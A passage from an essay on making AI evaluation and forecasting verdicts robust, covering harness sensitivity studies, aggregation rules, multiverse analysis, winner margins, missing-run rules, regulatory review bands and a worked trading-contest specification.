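A limit would also have to specify which models count. Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If the limit applied only to released models, Anthropic could stay within it even though an internal model had already exceeded it. Pachocki proposes limiting development, which suggests that internal models should count, but outsiders would learn of a breach only if the company told them.

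Kaplan wants companies to track pretraining loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. That would make the limit harder to get around, but someone would have to decide how to combine the measures. With the two limits from the example, 0.89 for loss and 145 for the index, GPT-4.5 crosses only the first and o3 only the second. A rule that stops any model crossing either limit would stop both models, while a rule that requires crossing both would stop neither.

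## How to write specifications that hold up

An evaluator can test whether a verdict is fragile before anyone disputes it by listing the defensible specifications, working out the verdict under each one, and seeing whether the winner changes. Trying a different average takes seconds if the results already exist, but trying a different harness means running every model again.

### One test under 26 harnesses

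Parupudi did the expensive version in August 2026, with twelve open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four well-known benchmarks. The harnesses differed in three ways:

- the order of the four options, which was either the original order or one of five fixed shuffles
- the format of the prompt, including whether it labelled the options with letters or digits
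- the scoring method, which either read the model's written answer or took the option that the model rated most likely

Four written-answer prompts, each with the options in six different orders, make 24 harnesses. Two more harnesses score the options by likelihood, where order has no effect. Every model answered every question under all 26 harnesses, producing about 1.15 million graded answers.

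Four models came first under at least one harness.

| Model | Harnesses won | Median lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 181.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8 | 98.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 3 |

This set of possible winners is more informative than the average change in rank, because it shows which models an honest evaluator could have declared the best. But the margins matter too. Llama won by one question and Mixtral by three, and Mixtral drops out of the set without one of the four benchmarks.

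Gemma's score ranged from 31% to 89% with no change to the model or the questions. The scoring method affected scores the most. Under Parupudi's reference harness, the models averaged 75% correct. That average falls to 60% if a question counts only when a model gets it right in every option order, to 40% if the model must instead get it right in every prompt format, and to 31% if it must instead get it right under every scoring method.

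Which of the top two models won depended mainly on the labels. Gemma won all twelve harnesses that used the two simplest letter formats, and Qwen won all six that used digits. On the fourth prompt, which also used letters, Gemma won in four orders and Qwen in two.

Some of this may reflect how well models follow instructions about format. The models had at most eight tokens for an answer, and a program searched the output for a lone letter or digit and marked the answer wrong if it found none. The main letter prompt asked for "the letter only", while the digit prompt just ended with "Answer (1-4):", so the two differed in more than their labels.

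If a reader rejects both the digit prompt and likelihood scoring, 18 harnesses remain, and Gemma wins 16 of them. Qwen wins the other two by 10 and 22 questions, or at most 0.6 percentage points. The large reversal between the two models therefore depends on accepting the digit prompt as defensible. Anyone can check this because Parupudi published the winner and margin for every harness.

Parupudi also recommends comparing two models only on questions that each answers consistently, either always right or always wrong, under all 26 harnesses. Neighboring models tie on those questions. This advice is less convincing because only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions qualify for any pair of neighbors, and adding harnesses can only shrink that set, so with enough of them almost any two models would tie.

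Shortening the test to save money makes the problem worse. With 100 random questions, the number of possible winners rises from four to about five. Choosing the 100 questions that best separate strong models from weak ones raises it to 5.7 on average, because those questions are also unusually sensitive to the harness.

### Larger models and agents

We can't assume these figures apply to the leading models or to agents, because Parupudi tested neither. The best evidence on agents comes from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. It estimated how closely two harnesses agree when ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, so changing the harness can leave a ranking almost intact or largely reorder it.

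Adding tasks doesn't solve this. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance between models that persists across harnesses, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better. With unlimited tasks and $n$ harnesses, the reliability of the model ranking can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n}.$$

If the two variances are equal, reliability can reach at most 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. In the real data, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. But spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a ranking across different kinds of work from about 0.44 to 0.75.

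Rankings of complete systems (a model in a fixed harness) were far more reliable, at 0.94 or above, so a buyer who will use the agent exactly as tested can ignore much of the problem.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding one search helper to the harness reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that new harnesses roughly preserve the order of models, since it is hard to build one that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. Both can be right, because a new harness can reorder models with similar scores without reordering those that are far apart.

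Running an agent evaluation under 26 harnesses is rarely affordable. A year of simulated shop-keeping with GPT-6 Astra cost $810, so five runs under each of 26 harnesses would cost about $105,000 for that model alone.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) recommends a less demanding plan of choosing a few alternatives in advance and also repeating each set-up unchanged. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts, under eight sets of instructions. Repeating the default instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed it on 26.9%, only 5.7 percentage points more than repetition alone.

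The repeats also showed how little a rank can mean. Among 28 models, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th in three identical runs.

One change in the instructions did affect the overall result. When the judge explained its reasoning before choosing, GPT-4.1 mini had a modest lead, scoring between 52.6 and 54.5 in every run on a scale where 50 is a draw. When the judge gave only its choice, the result was close to a draw, with scores between 49.3 and 50.0.

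### Aggregation rules that disagree, and three that don't

Changing the aggregation rule takes almost no effort. In July 2026, Gilda and Gilda reranked 22 models on HELM Capabilities, a public leaderboard from Stanford, by each model's lowest score on five tests instead of its mean score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th to 12th because it scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

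The minimum and the mean are two points in a family of rules. If the scores run from $s_{(1)}$, the highest, to $s_{(n)}$, the lowest, the combined score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,s_{(i)},$$

with weights $w_i$ that add up to one. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the last score gives the minimum. In an example from the paper, a model scores 0.95, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.41. Its mean is 0.79 and its minimum 0.41, and a rule halfway between the two gives 0.60.

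Gilda and Gilda want evaluators to declare which of these rules they use. They suggest leaning towards the minimum score when failure on one test undermines the others. For example, fluent writing is worth little if the facts are wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model's Spanish and English scores, because poor Spanish doesn't make its English less useful.

The minimum also has a weakness, because it compares raw scores from tests of different difficulty. If one test is much harder than the rest, nearly every model's worst score will be on that test, and the other tests will hardly count. The paper's example of a weakest score, from the ten-test leaderboard where the two top fives had no model in common, is a translation score of 0.26. That score measures word overlap with a reference translation, and even good translations usually fall well short of 1. Putting the tests on a common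 scale before taking the minimum would make the rule easier to defend.

The mean and minimum rankings on that ten-test board had a correlation of 0.89 across all 54 models, so a high correlation over a whole table doesn't guarantee that the two rules agree about the top.

In *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), an AI judge compared interactive data dashboards built by seven models, with human-made dashboards as an eighth entry. Three aggregation rules ranked the entries in the same order: the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses, a similar model that assumes a different bell-shaped curve, and the average share of comparisons won.

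This agreement is only weak evidence, because two of the three rules could hardly have disagreed. The Bradley–Terry order always matches the order by wins when every pair is compared equally often. That was nearly true here, since the ranking used 3,325 of the 3,360 comparisons possible with 120 tasks and 28 pairs.

Other checks tested the ranking harder. Weighting the 14 topics equally swapped DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose scores were close. Replacing the judge with a model from another company preserved the order of 26 of the 28 pairs of models. GPT-5.5 came first in all 300 random samples of 100 tasks, so its first place looks reliable for this judge and these tasks.

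Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, show how to report a mixed result. They scored eight models on how readily they switch between reporting expert opinion and giving their own, then recomputed the ranking with different weights. The same four models led and the same two came last under every combined rule. The order within the top three depended on the weights, so Liu and Ren named no winner. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) offers a compact format for such results. It keeps the ordinary mean and adds one mark for whether a model's rank holds when the datasets change and another for whether it holds when the ranking rule changes.

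### Where the method comes from

Psychologists and statisticians developed this approach for a similar problem. A researcher testing whether a treatment works has to decide which participants to exclude, how to define the outcome and which statistical model to fit. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel proposed multiverse analysis in 2016 to show how such choices affect the results.

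Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed specification-curve analysis. It sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and lists the choices that produced each one below it, so a reader can see whether all the positive results share one questionable choice. It also tests whether the whole curve could have arisen if there were no effect.

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, twenty-nine teams analyzed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

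*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) starts from a finite set of specifications that the researcher usually chooses beforehand. The simplest summary of the results is their range, though it ignores how uncertain each result is. The range of the score difference between two AI systems is enough to show whether the verdict reverses, because a reversal changes the sign of the difference.

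Researchers can now find specifications that one person might not think of. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) maps the choices made in 207 analyses by AI agents and 31 by human teams, all of the same data. The map shows which choices analysts make, but a common choice can still be a bad one. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternative specifications, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that no set of alternatives is the "correct" one.

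### Minimum margins and "no clear winner"

Most people who write a bet or a law can't run a multiverse analysis, but they can write rules that depend less on any one choice. One simple rule is to declare a winner only if the lead is at least some margin $m$. A change of specification then has to move the difference in scores by at least $2m$ to turn "A wins" into "B wins". A slightly smaller lead can still change the result, but only from "A wins" to "no clear winner", which is a less serious error.

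The right margin depends on the test. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared neighboring entries in the top 30 of SWE-bench Verified using only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If two agents are equally good, each should win about half of those tasks. None of the 29 neighboring pairs differed significantly. The typical pair disagreed on 61 tasks, and their total scores differed by one task. For the difference to be significant, one agent would have to win at least 39 of the 61, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points.

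A rule that requires clear evidence can still produce winners. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and agents of more varied ability, the same method separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

The number of comparisons matters too. Of the 435 pairs among the top 30, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple tests and 41 after it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) likewise recommends pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons.

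A finding of "no clear winner" doesn't show that two systems are equally good. To show that, an evaluator has to state in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues set no such limit, so they don't claim that the leaders are equal.

### When to read a score, and from which source

Averaging several readings protects a verdict from one odd moment. To move a seven-day average by $10, someone would have to distort a single day's reading by $70. But averaging does little about ordinary luck in a trading contest. If an account's value follows a random walk for $T$ days, the average over the last $w$ days has a variance proportional to

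$$T-\tfrac{2}{3}w.$$

In a 90-day quarter, a seven-day window reduces the typical effect of luck by less than 3%, because most of the luck has accumulated before the window opens.

Evaluators should read every system's score at the same moment. This takes little effort, and it would have prevented much of the confusion over Alpha Arena's two closing tables if the readings were indeed hours apart. If the reading fails for one system, the evaluator can drop that moment for every system instead of using an older value.

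A specification should also identify the version of its source. Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* gives its definitions and resolution conditions version numbers so that forecasters can tell which ones applied when they made a forecast. Version numbers would also help with leaderboards that change their scoring. Gilda and Gilda revised the output format of their test harness 13 times in five weeks, and scripts written for one version could misread another without raising an error.

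A specification that freezes the version of a source should also freeze the scoring scale. In Liu and Ren's study, one part of the score depends on the highest values among the eight models, so adding a ninth could change the other scores. They plan to use a fixed ceiling next time. Freezing a source can also preserve its errors, so the rules need a cutoff date for corrections.

### Missing runs

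Runs go missing for different reasons, and a specification should include a rule for each. SWE-bench's published scores count a missing result as a failure. That makes sense if the agent crashed, but not if the problem was with the evaluator's equipment, as with OpenAI's 23 missing tasks. Parupudi dropped two models that froze while loading, and Liu and Ren dropped DeepSeek-R1 because its long reasoning broke their grading system, so neither exclusion is evidence of how good those models are.

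Because of a mismatch between two programs, Gilda and Gilda's harness recorded every failed script as a success, and ordinary software tests didn't catch the error. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse study in social science, found that one language model failed completely in 36 cases and that such problems are much more common than published research suggests.

A workable rule is to repeat a run if the evaluator's equipment failed and to count it as a failure if the agent failed. If nobody can tell which failed, the evaluator can test the worst case for the apparent winner by counting its missing runs as failures and its rivals' missing runs as successes. The verdict is safe if the same agent still wins. For example, if agent A leads agent B by 50 successes to 45 and each has 10 missing runs, the verdict isn't safe because B could win by 55 to 50.

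### Linked questions and named resolvers

Some questions can reasonably be read in two or three ways, and it may be better to ask each version separately. "Will an AI win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad?" could have been one question about any model and another about open-source models. The difference between their market prices would have shown how much the open-source condition mattered.

Even a detailed rule will eventually meet a case its author didn't expect. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell meat grown from cells for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it wasn't clear what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and the bettors had to find an arbiter. They could have named one in 2016, when neither knew whom a ruling would favor.

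*Systematizing epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating general principles with a procedure for working out the details later. Metaculus favors the first, with conditions that leave little room for discretion. A sensible compromise is to follow the wording where it is clear and use a statement of intent only where it isn't, so that the resolver can't overturn a result just because it seems contrary to the spirit of the question.

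The headline needs as much care as the detailed rules. Metaculus' *Question writing* recommends moving complicated details to the fine print, which keeps a question readable but makes it easier for traders to miss a clause. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a Kalshi market about US debt in which many traders lost real money because the rules didn't match the headline.

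### Review bands around legal thresholds

A law can replace a single line with a band in which a regulator looks at more evidence. The width of the band should reflect the error in the measurement. With the EU's 30% tolerance, a reported total of $C$ operations leaves it unclear whether the true figure is above $10^{25}$ whenever

$$7.7\times10^{24} < C < 1.43\times10^{25}.$$

A regulator could exempt models below this band, cover those above it, and review those inside it using test results and user counts. Inflection-2, at about $10^{25}$ operations, would have gone to review. Llama 3.1 405B, at $3.8\times10^{25}$, would still have been covered automatically.

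The edges of the band are thresholds too, but crossing one has a smaller effect, because a developer just inside the band faces a review instead of the full set of duties. The band also makes the law harder to avoid. A developer planning $1.01\times10^{25}$ operations could escape a single threshold by cutting 1%, but would have to cut about 24% to get below the band.

Such a law would need a deadline for the review and a rule for what applies in the meantime. Otherwise a slow regulator would effectively exempt or cover every model in the band.

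### Rewriting "the best trading agent this quarter"

The question "Which is the best trading agent this quarter?" doesn't specify which agents count, what "best" means or when to check. The version below is for the first quarter of 2027.

| Clause | Rule |
|---|---|
| Headline | Which agent's typical account held the most money at the end of the quarter? |
| Intent | To find the agent that would have left an ordinary owner richest without any help |
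| Entrants | Agents registered by 24 December, with the model, prompt and tools fixed |
| Accounts | Five per agent, each starting with $10,000 at midnight UTC on 1 January |
| Quantity | Cash plus open positions at the exchange's own valuation, minus trading and model fees |
| Readings | Noon UTC on each day from 25 to 31 March, for all accounts at once |
| Aggregation | The median of each agent's five accounts at each reading, then the mean of the seven medians |
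| Winner | At least $300 ahead of every other agent, or else "no clear winner" |
| Missing data | Drop a reading for everyone if the exchange fails; count a crashed agent's account as it stands |
| Source | The exchange's public records, with corrections accepted until 7 April |
| Resolver | A named person with no stake, who uses the intent only where the rules are unclear |

The organizers could choose the $300 margin after a trial in December. They would run one agent in two groups of five accounts and measure how much the groups' results differed by chance.

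The people writing a specification should test its rule on hypothetical outcomes, including awkward ones, before using it. Each cell below gives the seven-day average, then the last reading.

| Ending | Agent A | Agent B | Last reading alone | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lead | $12,000 / $12,100 | $11,200 / $11,300 | A | A |
| B jumps on the last day | $11,500 / $11,500 | $11,157 / $12,100 | B | A |
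| A collapses on the last day | $12,143 / $10,600 | $11,400 / $11,400 | B | A |
| Close finish | $11,500 / $11,480 | $11,450 / $11,520 | B | No clear winner |

The third row shows a fault in the draft. Agent A wins by $743 on the average, but its owner ends the quarter with $800 less than B's. Like the peak, the average counts money that A has since lost.

Adding "and not behind any other agent on the last reading" to the winner clause fixes this. The second and third endings then have no clear winner, so only one case in four has a winner. Someone who cares only about the owner's final wealth could fairly object that B should win the third, but that would let one reading settle the contest by itself.

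Linked questions can cover some of what the main question leaves out. The organizers could also ask which agent had the smallest fall from a peak, and whether the winner beat an account that held only cash.

Even a clear win would be weak evidence of skill, because a quarter is short for a trading contest. The five accounts show how much an agent's results vary between runs, but all five trade in the same market, so they can't show how the agent would have done in a different quarter. The new headline question is therefore which agent held the most money rather than which was best.

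### Objections

The hardest objection is that someone still has to decide which specifications are defensible, and that person may have an interest in the result. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six small models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as search, using about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 datasets. Someone who chose the prompts for every model could put any of the six first, including the one that normally came last. A developer that chose only its own model's prompts could still move that model from fifth to third.

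Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem, and so does having a neutral person draw the prompts at random after entries close. Publishing the list of specifications ahead of the results lets people object before they know which side their objection would help. None of this removes the judgment, but a full table of results lets a critic drop the specifications they reject and see what remains, as with Parupudi's digit prompts.

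Stricter rules also produce more ties. If SWE-bench Verified had required a statistically significant lead over the next entry, none of the top 29 places would have had a clear winner. A buyer still has to choose, and can reasonably decide between tied agents on price or speed. A news outlet or a developer has less use for a tie, which is one reason to expect leaderboards to keep showing exact ranks.

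Betting also becomes harder. A third outcome, "no clear winner", divides the money among more contracts, and traders have to estimate its probability. Averaging and correction periods delay the payout. In the discussion of the Kalshi debt market, the same commenter accepted that many markets are too vague but warned that many people wouldn't be willing to put in the work if every question had to be as precise as those on Metaculus. A short rule with an obvious weakness may be fine for a bet between friends.

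Regulators face the same trade-off with more at stake. A review band needs staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and developers whose models fall inside it have to wait. It also gives officials discretion, which a company with good lawyers may be able to exploit. A single threshold is cheaper to enforce and harder to dispute. If few models come near it, the occasional arbitrary result may be a smaller problem than running the reviews.
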